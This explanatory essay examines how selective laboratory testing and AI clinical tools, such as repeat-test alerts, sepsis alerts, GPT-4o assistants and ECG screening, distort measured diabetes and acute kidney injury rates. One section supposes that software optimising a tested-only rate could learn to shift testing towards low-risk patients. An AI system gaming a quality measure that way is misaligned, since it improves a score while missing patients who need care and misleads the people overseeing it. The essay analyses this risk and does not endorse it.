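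We cannot tell from the results which situation applies, because we would need the results of tests that nobody ran. Yang and colleagues think that routine laboratory data are often missing not at random, since unrecorded differences in health, access to care and clinical judgment affect both whether a test is done and what it finds. That seems right for tests that doctors order because they are worried.

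Software could make selective testing easier to account for. If a tool prompted orders strictly according to a score, the clinic saved every score, and doctors followed every prompt, the reason for each test would be in the records, whereas a doctor's unease about how a patient looked usually goes unrecorded. In practice, doctors will ignore some prompts and order other tests themselves, so results would be missing for a mixture of recorded and unrecorded reasons.

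Introducing a tool can also change what a missing result means. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, uses synthetic data to show how this can weaken a prediction model. Before the tool is introduced, a patient may have gone untested because a doctor saw no cause for concern, and a model can learn to treat the missing result as a good sign. Once the model is in use and people know which variables matter, they may record them differently, so that a missing result no longer carries the same information. Similarly, an evaluator's assumption about untested patients may be reasonable for the year before a tool is introduced but poor for the year after.

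### How much testing depends on health

The arithmetic doesn't show whether testing and health are related closely enough to matter. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, provide some of the broadest evidence. They studied 669,452 patients who had contact with either of two large Boston hospitals in the year starting July 2005. They measured how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether each patient was still recorded as alive three years after that year ended.

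Their first analysis used only whether a patient had a given test on record, not the result, and adjusted for age, sex and race. Having the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, or 86%. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and a prostate test that the hospitals often ordered at routine check-ups. The covariance can therefore be positive for one test and negative for another in the same hospital.

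The second analysis compared how well test results and their timing predicted survival. For each patient and test, the researchers picked one result at random from the year and looked up the previous one, if there was one. One set of models used the values and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low, and the other used the hour and weekday of the orders and the time between them. Either kind of information improved on predictions from age, sex and race for 174 tests. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of these (68%), including creatinine, glucose and HbA1c.

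White blood cell counts are an example of this. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 p.m. even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% after a low count and 91.4% after a high one. Being tested at 4 a.m. was therefore itself a sign of higher risk. More of the early-morning patients were inpatients, but that explained only some of the difference.

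An October 2018 correction to *Biases in electronic health record data* changed the printed range of one axis on the graph of survival by hour for white cell counts. It did not change the numbers above.

These findings have limits as evidence about AI tools. Agniel and colleagues used very simple models because they wanted to compare timing with results, not predict death accurately. Timing may also carry some biological information, since some substances in the blood vary over the day. More importantly, the outcome was survival, so the study doesn't show how HbA1c differs between patients who have the test and patients who don't, which the clinic's covariance depends on. But it does make it hard to believe that the covariance is usually zero, and a hospital that assumes so ought to give a reason.

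Pivovarov, Albers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Identifying and Mitigating Biases in EHR Laboratory Tests* that much of the information in a single laboratory test lies in the context in which somebody ordered it. A given creatinine value, for example, means something different in chronic kidney disease than in acute kidney injury. In a study of 70 tests and 14,000 patients that Agniel and colleagues cite, Pivovarov also found that the time since the previous test added information beyond the value itself. An AI tool that orders tests at fixed intervals removes some of that information, because a short gap no longer means that a doctor was worried.

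### Blood clots and the hospitals that look for them

The same problem occurs in hospital quality measurement, even without AI. After major surgery, some patients develop a clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lungs. American hospitals report how often these clots occur. Doctors confirm them with scans, mainly ultrasound of the legs and CT of the chest, and hospitals differ greatly in how readily they order these scans. A hospital that scans more will find more clots and may therefore look worse, an effect called surveillance bias.

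*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined 954,926 Medicare discharges from 2,786 hospitals after 11 kinds of major operation. It sorted the hospitals into quarters by how often they scanned for clots. Hospitals in the lowest quarter averaged 32 scans per 1,000 discharges, and those in the highest averaged 167. After adjustment for patients' risk, the measured rate of clots rose with each quarter, from 5.0 to 13.5 per 1,000.

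Two other results make it less likely that hospitals scanned more only because their patients had more clots. Hospitals that scored best on size, accreditation and quality programmes gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those that scored worst (95.5% against 93.3%), yet had more measured clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). The lowest-scanning hospitals found roughly one clot for every six scans, while the highest-scanning hospitals found one for every twelve. If the extra scans had all gone to patients with equally strong symptoms, the highest-scanning hospitals should have found more clots per scan.

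Because critics also questioned the study's reliance on billing data, much the same team used detailed clinical records from 208 hospitals for a follow-up, *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014). The clot rate within 30 days of surgery rose from 1.13% in the hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% in those that scanned most. This 1.7-fold difference was smaller than the 2.7-fold difference in the billing data, though the hospitals and definitions also differed. Scanning was the dominant influence on a hospital's rate, and no other hospital characteristic had a significant association with it. Neither study assigned scanning at random, so some of the difference may reflect sicker patients. Ju, Chung and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the measure probably shouldn't be used for public reporting or setting hospitals'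 pay.

Unlike the invented clinic's measure, the clot measure includes every surgical patient in its denominator and normally counts a patient without a scan as having no clot. Under that rule, missed cases always lower the rate, so it rises whenever more of them are found. If the clinic counted untested patients as well controlled, it would report 14.0% with even testing, 15.6% with Tool A and 12.4% with Tool B, all well below the true 20%. Official diabetes measures do the opposite and count an untested patient as poorly controlled.

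## How AI tools change who is tested and when

Testing is selective even where no AI tool is in use. In *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues examined 13,115 adult visits to American emergency departments in 2021. Staff ordered at least one of 20 common laboratory tests in 59.3% of them. People aged 65 or over made up 29.5% of the visits with tests and 15.6% of those without, and chronic kidney disease was also more common among the tested (6.9% against 1.9%). A machine-learning model predicted testing fairly well from the patient's complaint, vital signs and history. Given one visit with tests and one without, it rated the tested visit as more likely to include tests about 83% of the time.

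An AI tool can therefore only change an existing selection of who is tested and when. The best evidence that tools do this comes from randomised trials that count tests in each group, because testing also changes over time for reasons unrelated to software. Such counts are available for only some of the ways software can affect testing.

### Discouraging a repeat test

The clearest results concern software meant to reduce testing. Hospital doctors often set a blood test to repeat every day, and the order can keep running after the patient is stable. SmartAlert, developed at Stanford, predicts whether the next result will be stable and, if so, prompts the doctor to reconsider the repeat. In *SmartAlert*, Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised pilot covering 9,270 admissions to eight acute care units in two hospitals, from 15 August 2024 to 15 March 2025. Patients averaged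 1.54 complete blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, 15% fewer than the 1.82 in the control group.

The pilot covered blood counts, not creatinine or HbA1c, so it is only indirect evidence about kidney or glucose measures. In *Impact of a Machine Learning-Driven Smartalert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering*, Acharya, Liang and colleagues report plans to extend the tool to the basic metabolic panel, which includes creatinine and glucose, so more direct evidence may follow.

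Liang and colleagues found no adverse effect on their secondary safety outcomes. This is reassuring about a modest cut in testing, roughly one blood count fewer for every three or four alerts. But a pilot in two hospitals could miss uncommon harms, and doctors often discover some harms, such as slow bleeding, through a blood count. If a safety outcome depended on blood counts, the alert would make any harm it caused harder to detect.

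Which tests were cut affects a calculated rate more than how many were cut. The developers trained SmartAlert on seven years of records and interviewed 20 clinicians to decide what should count as stable. When it predicted a stable result, the next blood count within 28 hours was stable 87% of the time. SmartAlert therefore discourages tests based on their expected results. If doctors follow its advice, patients with unstable blood counts will be over-represented in the remaining results. This is the covariance between outcome and testing that biases a tested-only rate, and it results from the tool working as intended.

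Such a change could be hard to see in hospital totals. Acharya and colleagues describe software that screened 9,537 patients but showed doctors an alert only 213 times, for 146 of those patients. Repeat testing within 28 hours was 29% lower after these visible alerts than after silent ones, which the software logged without interrupting the doctor.

A simple rule can have a much larger effect. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, tested a pop-up at three University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) hospitals between May and August 2025. The trial included 333 inpatients whose doctors had begun to order HbA1c less than 30 days after the previous test, or while a result was pending. For 172 of them, chosen at random, the pop-up showed the earlier result and removed the new order unless the doctor chose to keep it. Doctors signed 18 orders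 for these patients (10%) and 104 for the other 161 (65%).

The UCLA pop-up used no AI, but it applied to HbA1c, one of the two tests that matter most here. After the trial, UCLA turned it on for all adult inpatients and extended it to cover repeat thyroid and cholesterol tests. An analyst comparing UCLA's inpatient HbA1c results from 2024 and 2026 would need to know about these changes, even though the laboratory had not changed.

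### Prompting tests with alerts and advice

A risk alert can increase testing even if it never mentions a test. The trial *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, among 60,055 patients in Saudi Arabia. Within 12 hours of an alert, patients in the screening group were 30% more likely than the others (95% confidence interval 16% to 45%) to be tested for blood lactate, which tends to rise when the body's tissues are short of oxygen.

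The comparison is a good one because the alert also ran on the control wards, hidden from staff, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. The researchers could therefore compare patients who had set off the same alarm. However, the alert used a short bedside checklist, according to NEJM Journal Watch, so the trial is evidence about alerts in general and not about machine learning. In-hospital deaths within 90 days were also 15% lower with screening. More testing can evidently accompany better care, so a change in ordering gives an evaluator no reason to assume that the benefit is false.

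Some alerts lead to few tests, so a count of alerts is a poor substitute for a count of tests. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, staff measured lactate in 19.7% of 659 children who had a sepsis alert at admission, compared with 77.1% of children who had no alert but whose doctors suspected sepsis. The study was observational, and the two groups were probably very different, since staff went on to give sepsis treatment to only 8.2% of the children with alerts.

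There is less evidence about testing for alerts that do use machine learning. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial in a Thai hospital where such an alert raised the share of sepsis patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Clinicians responded to the alert, but the speed of antibiotic treatment doesn't show how many blood tests they ordered.

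The same gap appears in the Chicago trial of acute kidney injury (AKI) by Churpek and colleagues. A machine-learning score led to early visits from kidney specialists, whose advice could include further testing. The main results compare the two groups' kidney outcomes but not the number of creatinine tests they had after enrolment. Those counts would have shown whether both groups had the same chance of being found to have AKI, and a hospital running a similar trial should publish its own counts.

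Language-model assistants can also comment on tests directly. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. It reviews the notes at several points in a visit, including when the clinician orders tests, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red warning before they continue.

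The study compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed records judged that important tests were missing in 32.9% of visits with the tool and 36.5% of visits without it. They judged some tests unjustified in 15.8% of visits with the tool and 13.9% without it, but this difference was not significant. Both differences are consistent with more testing when the tool was used, but they are based on physicians' opinions of the records rather than counts of tests. The study also did not randomise individual patients, and several of its authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

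*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, which randomised 103 clinicians who saw 9,691 patients. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, which was not a significant difference. The main results don't give laboratory tests by group either, but clinicians with the assistant classed fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (adjusted odds ratio 0.88). The researchers suggest this may be because the assistant identified some patients as already diabetic. If so, a tool can also change who belongs in the denominator of a diabetes measure.

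### Looking for undiagnosed patients

Other tools look for people with undiagnosed disease. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested one on 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital. The tool analyzes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity, and flags patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly. Doctors confirm the problem with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

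Doctors ordered a scan for 17.1% of patients when they could see the tool's alerts and 17.3% when they could not. Among the patients the tool flagged, scans found a weak heart in 79 of 231 (34.2%) with the alerts and 50 of 248 (20.2%) without them. New diagnoses among all patients were also higher with the alerts, at 1.5% compared with 1.1%. An evaluator who counted only scans would miss these differences.

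Doctors who saw the alerts also seem to have become better at choosing which flagged patients to scan. They scanned 37% of flagged patients, compared with 43% in the control group, yet found more cases. This is possibly because they consulted a heart specialist more often, for 29.3% of flagged patients compared with 23.5% in the control group. This explanation is tentative because Tsai and colleagues looked at consultations only after seeing the data.

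Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled this trial with two others in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. AI screening raised new diagnoses by 36% but had no significant effect on referrals for a scan (risk ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09). They rated the certainty of both results as low in their evidence table, partly because doctors knew which patients had the AI result. Two more trials have yet to report.

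One of the three trials, in Nigeria, gave a scan to every woman in the AI group, as its protocol required. Ahmed and colleagues sensibly left this trial out of the comparison of referrals, but they kept it in the comparison of diagnoses, even though scanning everyone in one group would by itself raise the number of diagnoses. The trial had only 1,195 of the 37,467 participants, and the two larger trials also found more diagnoses, so the pooled result probably doesn't depend on it.

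A diagnosis rate calculated only among tested patients can mislead, even in a randomised trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial in which software identified people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, so that clinics could offer them a test. Of the high-risk people in the screening group, 5.63% were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or a related condition, compared with 4.93% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. Among those who had the test, the figure was 9.41%.

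The fair comparison is 5.63% against 4.93%, because it keeps everyone in the group to which the trial assigned them. Comparing 9.41% with 4.93% makes the software appear to have nearly doubled detection, but people who attend a heart test may differ from those who don't, and the control figure includes both.

### Changing visits and the hour of a draw

An AI tool can affect testing even if it has nothing to do with diagnosis. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multi-site study in which using them was associated with 0.49 more visits a week, presumably per clinician. The increase is small, but each extra visit is another chance for someone to order a blood test.

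Scribes may also affect which conditions doctors pursue. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, doctors diagnosed depression, prescribed an antidepressant or made a mental health referral in 14% of visits with an AI scribe and 16% to 17% of visits without one. The study was observational and did not concern laboratory tests, so it only suggests that note-writing software could affect whether doctors identify cases.

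Software can also move a test to another time of day. Some hospitals use their ordering software to offer a draw at 6 a.m. or 10 p.m. instead of the usual 4 a.m. one, so that stable patients can sleep. An AI tool that scheduled draws could do the same for selected patients. An analyst could then infer less from the hour of a draw about how worried the doctor was, and a delay of a few hours can change whether two creatinine tests fall within the 48-hour window for AKI. None of the trials above measured this effect, so it is plausible for AI tools but there is little direct evidence for it.

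### Do clinicians or software decide?

The second premise is about what causes tests to be ordered, so it can hold even when a clinician reads the software's advice and decides what to do. A developer might object that the software itself orders nothing, which is a reasonable point about responsibility. In the UCLA trial, doctors in both groups had the same authority to order HbA1c, and the only planned difference was the pop-up. They signed 65% of the orders in one group and 10% in the other.

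Even a doctor who disagrees with an alert may end up doing what it recommends. UCLA doctors clicked a button 34 times to say that the test was still needed, but in 16 of these cases nobody signed the order. Sarkisian and colleagues don't establish why. The doctors may have changed their minds, or the extra step may have made them forget.

Clinicians in Kenya were only slightly more independent. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's red warnings. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%.

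A tool's influence also depends on when it gives its advice. Penda at first considered running AI Consult only when a patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change it. Penda therefore made the software check each part of the notes as soon as the clinician finished it. The clinician makes the final decision under either design, but the earlier advice is more likely to change it.

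A tool can still influence clinicians when it gives no warning. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits with a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because clinicians had learned what triggered the warnings. An analyst who counted only the orders that followed a warning would miss any change in testing that came from this learning.

In some cases, no person separately decides whether to run a follow-up test. *Projected Impact of Predefined Reflex Testing Algorithms* applied fixed rules to past requests for thyroid and prostate tests, to estimate how many tests a hospital could avoid if the first result determined whether the laboratory ran the next. A clinician would still request the first test. This was a modelling exercise, and nobody had yet put the rules into practice.

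Clinicians do filter what software recommends, as the Qatari alerts show. A hospital therefore has to count tests to find out how far testing has shifted, because it cannot work this out from the tool's design alone.

### Purpose, side effect and learned gaming

SmartAlert and the UCLA pop-up were designed specifically to change test ordering. Intended changes like these are the easiest to find, because the developers count tests to show that the tool works. But the people who calculate the hospital's quality measures may not know about the changes.

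A change in ordering is a side effect when the tool has some other aim, as with extra visits after a clinic adopts AI scribes, and people may not be looking for it. Some cases are mixed. The pharmacists in North Carolina meant to increase creatinine testing, but any resulting rise in the measured AKI rate was a side effect.

Learned gaming would be a separate problem. Many AI systems adjust their behaviour to improve a score. If that score is a laboratory measure and the system can influence who is tested, changing who is tested may be an easier way to improve the score than making anyone healthier.

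The invented clinic shows how this could happen. Suppose it again starts by testing 70% of each risk group and then tries two phone reminders, each of which produces 120 extra tests. The first reminder appeals to low-risk patients, so the clinic tests 540 of them and still tests 280 high-risk patients. It finds 152 people above 9% among the 820 tested, or 18.5%. The second appeals to high-risk patients, so the clinic tests all 400 of them and 420 low-risk patients. It finds 182 people above 9%, or 22.2%.

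Software that keeps whichever reminder gives the lower tested-only rate will choose the first one, even though the second finds 30 more people who need help. It can do this without any concept of cheating, just as a manager comparing the two reminders on a spreadsheet could make the same choice in good faith.

Researchers have already used machine learning to work out which tests to order in intensive care, as in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (2018). A system that learns when to order tests could game its reward only if that reward included a measure that a change in ordering can distort. None of the studies described here documents a clinical tool that learned to shift testing because it was rewarded for improving a laboratory measure, so for now gaming is best treated as a predicted risk.

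It would also be hard to recognise, because the laboratory data would look the same whether the software had learned to favour low-risk patients or those patients responded to reminders simply because they were more organised. The developer's records are more useful, since they should show what score the system was trained or tuned to improve. A hospital could also check whether testing shifts further towards low-risk patients with each update to the tool, though such a pattern would be grounds for suspicion rather than proof.

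The cause of a shift matters mainly for predicting next year's rate, because a system that is still learning may keep changing who is tested and may adapt if the hospital switches to another measure.

### Signs of an ordering shift

The simplest sign that an AI tool has changed testing is a change in the number of tests per eligible patient-day. An eligible patient-day is a day that a patient included in the measure spent in hospital. *Re-Purposing the Ordering of Routine Laboratory Tests in Hospitalized Medical Patients (RePORT)*, the plan for a trial in 16 Canadian hospitals, uses routine tests per patient-day as its main outcome. An outpatient clinic could use tests per eligible patient per year. Both measures must include patients who had no tests, or they will miss changes in who gets tested at all.

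A rise in testing is weak evidence against a tool without a comparison. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the number of laboratory panels per inpatient discharge rose from 7.8 in 2017 to 10.5 in 2021 and stayed there, while at similar hospitals it rose only from 5.5 to 6.1. The UCSF figures don't link the rise to an AI tool. Longer stays could also explain part of it, because the panels were counted per discharge, which is one reason to measure testing per patient-day instead. Wards without the tool are a useful comparison, though it is better to compare with patients whose alerts were generated but not shown to clinicians.

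The intervals between tests can change even if the total number of tests does not. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* found hundreds of HbA1c tests repeated within 24 hours, far too soon for a three-month average of blood sugar to change much. A pop-up like UCLA's would prevent most of these repeats. For creatinine, an evaluator should look at the share of gaps longer than 48 hours as well as the typical gap, because the typical gap can look normal even when staff have almost stopped testing some patients.

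The time of draw should be checked in the same way. If more samples come from the routine morning round and fewer from the middle of the afternoon, scheduled orders may be replacing orders that doctors placed because they were worried. Results should be compared within the same care setting, because moving patients between settings would change the pattern of testing even if the software had no effect. The protocol *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* cites a study in which staff measured lactate on time for 32% of patients with severe sepsis on ordinary wards, 55% in intensive care and 79% in emergency departments.

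The share of abnormal results shows what sort of patients get tested. It should be calculated per patient, not per result, because one very ill person with a daily creatinine test can contribute a dozen abnormal values. The threshold for "abnormal" also has to stay fixed.

An evaluator learns far more from each of these figures by calculating it separately for high-risk and low-risk patients. At the invented clinic, for example, Tool A barely changed the total number of patients tested but moved testing sharply towards the high-risk group. The groups should come from records made before the tool arrived. If the groups depend on recent test results, extra testing will move some patients into the high-risk group, and the comparison will be circular.

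When the number of tests goes up and the share of abnormal results goes down, this suggests that the extra tests are reaching healthier patients, but other causes can produce the same totals, as the clinic shows. The clots after surgery followed this pattern, with fewer clots per scan at the hospitals that scanned most.

| | Before | Reminder reaches low-risk patients | Treatment improves, testing rises evenly |
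|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients tested | 280 of 400 | 280 of 400 | 328 of 400 |
| Low-risk patients tested | 420 of 600 | 540 of 600 | 492 of 600 |
| Above 9% among high-risk patients tested | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| Above 9% among low-risk patients tested | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Above 9% among all tested | 140 of 700 (20.0%) | 152 of 820 (18.5%) | 152 of 820 (18.5%) |

In the middle column, nobody's health has changed. In the last column, better treatment has brought 15 high-risk patients below 9%, and the clinic tests 82% of each group. A reader can tell these two cases apart from the rows for each risk group, but not from the bottom row.

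The pattern doesn't show that the extra tests were wasteful either. With the reminder, the clinic found 12 more people above 9% than before, even though people above 9% made up a smaller share of those tested. The pattern also doesn't show that the tool caused the change, since a new clinic policy could have had the same effect in the same month.

Even the rates for each risk group include only patients who were tested. A fall from 35% to 31% among high-risk patients could mean that treatment had improved, or that staff had begun to test the healthier members of that group, much as doctors in Taiwan seem to have changed which flagged patients they scanned.

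## Acute kidney injury rates

Diagnosing acute kidney injury (AKI) from creatinine requires at least two results, because the diagnosis depends on a change. An AI tool that changes how often staff test patients, or on which days, can therefore change a hospital's AKI rate even if staff test exactly the same patients as before.

### Why more tests find more cases

An invented patient, a 50-year-old man, has creatinine levels of 0.9, 0.9, 1.5, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.0 mg/dL on the six days of his stay. *Epidemiology of Acute Kidney Injury in Denmark* (Jensen, 2023) sets out the KDIGO criteria for AKI beside two older definitions. The KDIGO criteria grade AKI in three stages. Stage 1 covers rises that meet the basic definition but stay below twice the baseline. In stage 2, creatinine reaches 2.0 to 2.9 times the baseline. Stage 3 begins at three times the baseline and also includes patients who start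 dialysis.

If staff test the man every day, his recorded value rises from 0.9 to 1.9, which is 2.1 times the baseline, so he is classified as having stage 2 AKI. If nobody orders a test on day 4, his highest recorded value is 1.5, or 1.7 times the baseline, and he is classified as having stage 1. If staff test him only on the first and last days, his recorded values are 0.9 and 1.0, and he is classified as having no AKI.

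An analyst looks for the largest rise from one value to a later one. An extra test can lower the lowest recorded value, raise the highest, or change neither, so the largest recorded rise can grow but can't shrink. The table counts every possible way of choosing test days for this patient.

| Days with a test | Possible schedules | Schedules that show AKI | Schedules that show stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
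| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 7 (47%) | 2 (13%) |
| 3 | 20 | 17 (85%) | 7 (35%) |
| 4 | 15 | 15 (100%) | 9 (60%) |
| 5 | 6 | 6 (100%) | 5 (83%) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

Even a measure limited to stage 2 or worse could miss this patient, because his creatinine is at least double the baseline on only one day. Almost any testing schedule would catch a patient whose creatinine quadrupled and stayed high for a week.

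The rule that more tests can only add cases depends on how the analyst picks the baseline. If the baseline is the average of all earlier results, an extra test can make a case look milder. By day 4 the man's average is 1.1, and 1.9 is only 1.7 times that. Without the day-3 test, the average would be 0.9 and he would be in stage 2.

Some of the added cases may also be false. Sawhney and Fraser (2017), in *Epidemiology of AKI*, cite a simulation by Lin and colleagues in which ordinary fluctuation between closely spaced tests was enough to produce a diagnosis.

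### How many cases hospitals miss

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2015), in *Epidemiology and Clinical Correlates of AKI in Chinese Hospitalized Adults*, tried to estimate how many cases are missed because of infrequent testing. They had records of 659,945 stays at nine large Chinese hospitals in 2013. Patients had no creatinine test in 8.6% of the stays and only one in 61.6%, so nobody could have diagnosed AKI from a change in creatinine in about 70% of stays. The main analysis covered 146,148 patients with at least two tests within a week. Their raw AKI rate was 10.7%; 7.4% developed it in hospital and 3.3% arrived with it.

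The researchers then corrected this figure in two steps. First, they took 448 patients with hospital-acquired AKI who had a creatinine result on all seven days after the baseline. As in the table above, but with real patients, they deleted results in every possible combination, 128 for each patient, and checked whether the remaining results still met the criteria. With a baseline and only one test in the following week, about 48% of cases no longer met them. Patients in the main analysis were tested on an average of 41% of their days in hospital, which corresponded to finding 76% of cases. Correcting for the missed 24% raised the hospital-acquired rate from 7.4% to 9.8% and the total to 13.1%.

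That figure still described only patients with repeated tests, whose risk of AKI differed from everyone else's. In the second step, Xu and colleagues modelled how the risk of AKI depended on age, sex, other illnesses and operations, then applied the model to the whole group, which gave an estimate of 11.6%.

A cruder method, dividing the 14,985 cases detected in the hospitals' records by all 659,945 stays, would have given a very different rate of 2.3%. This is slightly too low because the researchers counted only each patient's first stay. Several earlier Chinese studies treated patients without enough creatinine data as free of AKI and reported rates of 0.3% to 3.2%.

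Both corrections depend on uncertain assumptions. The first deletes results in every combination, which treats all patterns of testing as equally likely. Doctors tend to order a test when a patient looks worse, which should catch more peaks than chance would, so this correction may add too many cases. It could instead add too few, because the 448 patients with daily tests were probably sicker than most, and large, lasting rises are easier to catch. The second correction works only if the recorded characteristics account for the difference between patients with repeated tests and the others. I trust the direction of the first correction more than its exact size, and the 11.6% less than either.

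The same curve helps interpret the rise in AKI at the North Carolina children's hospital, where the share of exposed children with AKI went from 23.0% to 38.2% after pharmacists began preparing daily creatinine orders. If better detection explained the whole rise, the hospital must have been finding only about 60% of cases beforehand (23.0 ÷ 38.2). But it was already running about 0.77 creatinine tests per day of exposure, and among the Chinese patients, testing on 41% of days found 76% of cases. If the hospital had also been finding 76%, perfect detection would have raised its recorded rate from 23.0% to only about 30%. On these figures, better detection could explain up to half of the rise, and something else, such as sicker patients, would have to explain the rest. The comparison is rough because the curve comes mostly from adults, and an average of 0.77 tests a day may combine some children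 who had several with others who had none.

Gaps between tests distort acute kidney injury rates more when the definition has a short time window. Oliveira and colleagues applied three definitions to the same creatinine results from their Portuguese hospital. One was the 2007 Acute Kidney Injury Network (AKIN) definition, which requires every rise to happen within 48 hours. KDIGO later extended the window for relative rises to seven days.

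| Rule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Any AKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKIN: all rises within 48 hours | 1,042 | 140 | 32 | 1,214 (7.0%) |
| KDIGO: 48 hours or seven days | 1,260 | 241 | 71 | 1,572 (9.1%) |
| No time limit | 1,608 | 257 | 77 | 1,942 (11.2%) |

Without a time limit, 334 stays reached stage 2 or 3. KDIGO's rule kept 312 of them and AKIN's only 172, probably because 8,075 stays had a gap of more than 48 hours between tests, while only 601 had a gap of more than seven days. Even the bottom row omits any peak that rose and fell between two tests.

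### Which earlier result is the baseline?

Many patients have several earlier creatinine results, and researchers disagree about which to use as the baseline and often don't say which they used. *Developing an AKI consensus definition for database research*, a review of published studies, found no explanation of the baseline in 58 papers, a third of those it covered.

The choice of baseline creatinine can affect the measured AKI rate more than anything that happens to patients. Suppose someone's results over the past year were 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 mg/dL, and a test in the emergency department gives 1.3. That is 1.6 times the lowest earlier value, which counts as AKI, but only 1.3 times the average and 1.2 times the most recent value, which do not.

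In *Ambiguous definitions for baseline serum creatinine affect acute kidney diagnosis*, Niemantsverdriet, Khairoun and colleagues (2021) compared ways of defining baseline creatinine, using data from 47,373 emergency visits in Utrecht. By the KDIGO criteria, 16.2% of visits involved acute kidney injury when the baseline was the lowest earlier value, 6.2% when it was the most recent and 5.9% when it was the average.

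The researchers also varied how far back they looked for a baseline. When they used the lowest value as the baseline and counted only rises of at least 50%, they found AKI in 15.8% of visits with a look-back of a year and 9.0% with one of 45 days. The shorter period excluded many visits because the patient had no test in it. However, the rates for the other baselines stayed about the same, so a different mix of patients probably doesn't explain the fall. A longer period contains more results, so the lowest of them tends to be lower.

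An AI tool can therefore affect the AKI rate of a department that doesn't use it. If software in outpatient clinics prompts more creatinine tests, patients will later arrive at the emergency department with more results on file. An analyst who uses the lowest one as the baseline will then find more AKI. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues suggest that the most recent value may best represent a patient's usual kidney function. That value also depends much less on the number of earlier tests, although it can mislead if the patient was already ill when staff measured it.

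### Comparing regions and years

The same difficulties affect rates measured across whole populations. Sawhney and Fraser examined all creatinine results from Grampian, a Scottish region of about half a million people. The share of residents with at least one blood test a year grew from 27% in 2001 to 39% in 2014. Over that period, AKI by creatinine criteria rose from 11,269 to 12,923 cases per million residents, an increase of 15%, but fell from 41,816 to 33,337 cases per million people tested, a decrease of 20%. Hospital diagnosis codes for AKI quadrupled in the same years, which reflects doctors' awareness of the condition more than a change in how often it occurred.

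Wider testing tends to raise the rate of acute kidney injury per resident and lower the rate per person tested, so neither rate shows whether the condition became more common.

A later study suggests that more testing does not always mean more AKI. Sawhney, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *Acute kidney injury in the UK*, adjusted Grampian's rates for age and sex and found 147 cases per 10,000 adults in 2003, 151 in 2007 and 146 in 2012. The rate hardly changed even though community testing increased over those years. However, hospital inpatients were tested as often as before, and hospital tests alone were enough to identify most people with AKI. The extra tests may mostly have gone to people at low risk. If an AI tool prompts more testing, a hundred extra tests on a surgical ward could therefore affect the AKI rate far more than a thousand at routine check-ups.

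The study also compared Grampian with Swansea in Wales and Salford in England. In earlier research, yearly rates ranged from 18 to 250 cases per 10,000 people. When analysts in all three regions ran the same computer code on complete laboratory records, the adjusted rates were between 142 and 151. Sawhney, Bell and colleagues extended the approach to seven million people in Canada, Denmark and Scotland, and the rates were again close, at 134 to 162 per 10,000 person-years (*Harmonization of epidemiology of acute kidney injury and acute kidney disease*, 2022).

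Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from researchers' methods. The four regions in the larger study also tested at similar rates, with between 37% and 46% of people in each having a creatinine test in a given year, so the study does not rule out that testing makes a difference.

Differences in testing may have affected the AKI rates recorded in Salford and Grampian. Fewer people in Salford had two tests within a week of each other. With a look-back of up to a year, 114 people per 10,000 had AKI in Salford in 2012, 12% lower than the 130 in Grampian. When only creatinine rises within two days were counted, the rate was 38 in Salford, 32% lower than the 56 in Grampian. Grampian's older population may explain the first gap, but the larger second gap is consistent with Salford having fewer closely spaced tests.

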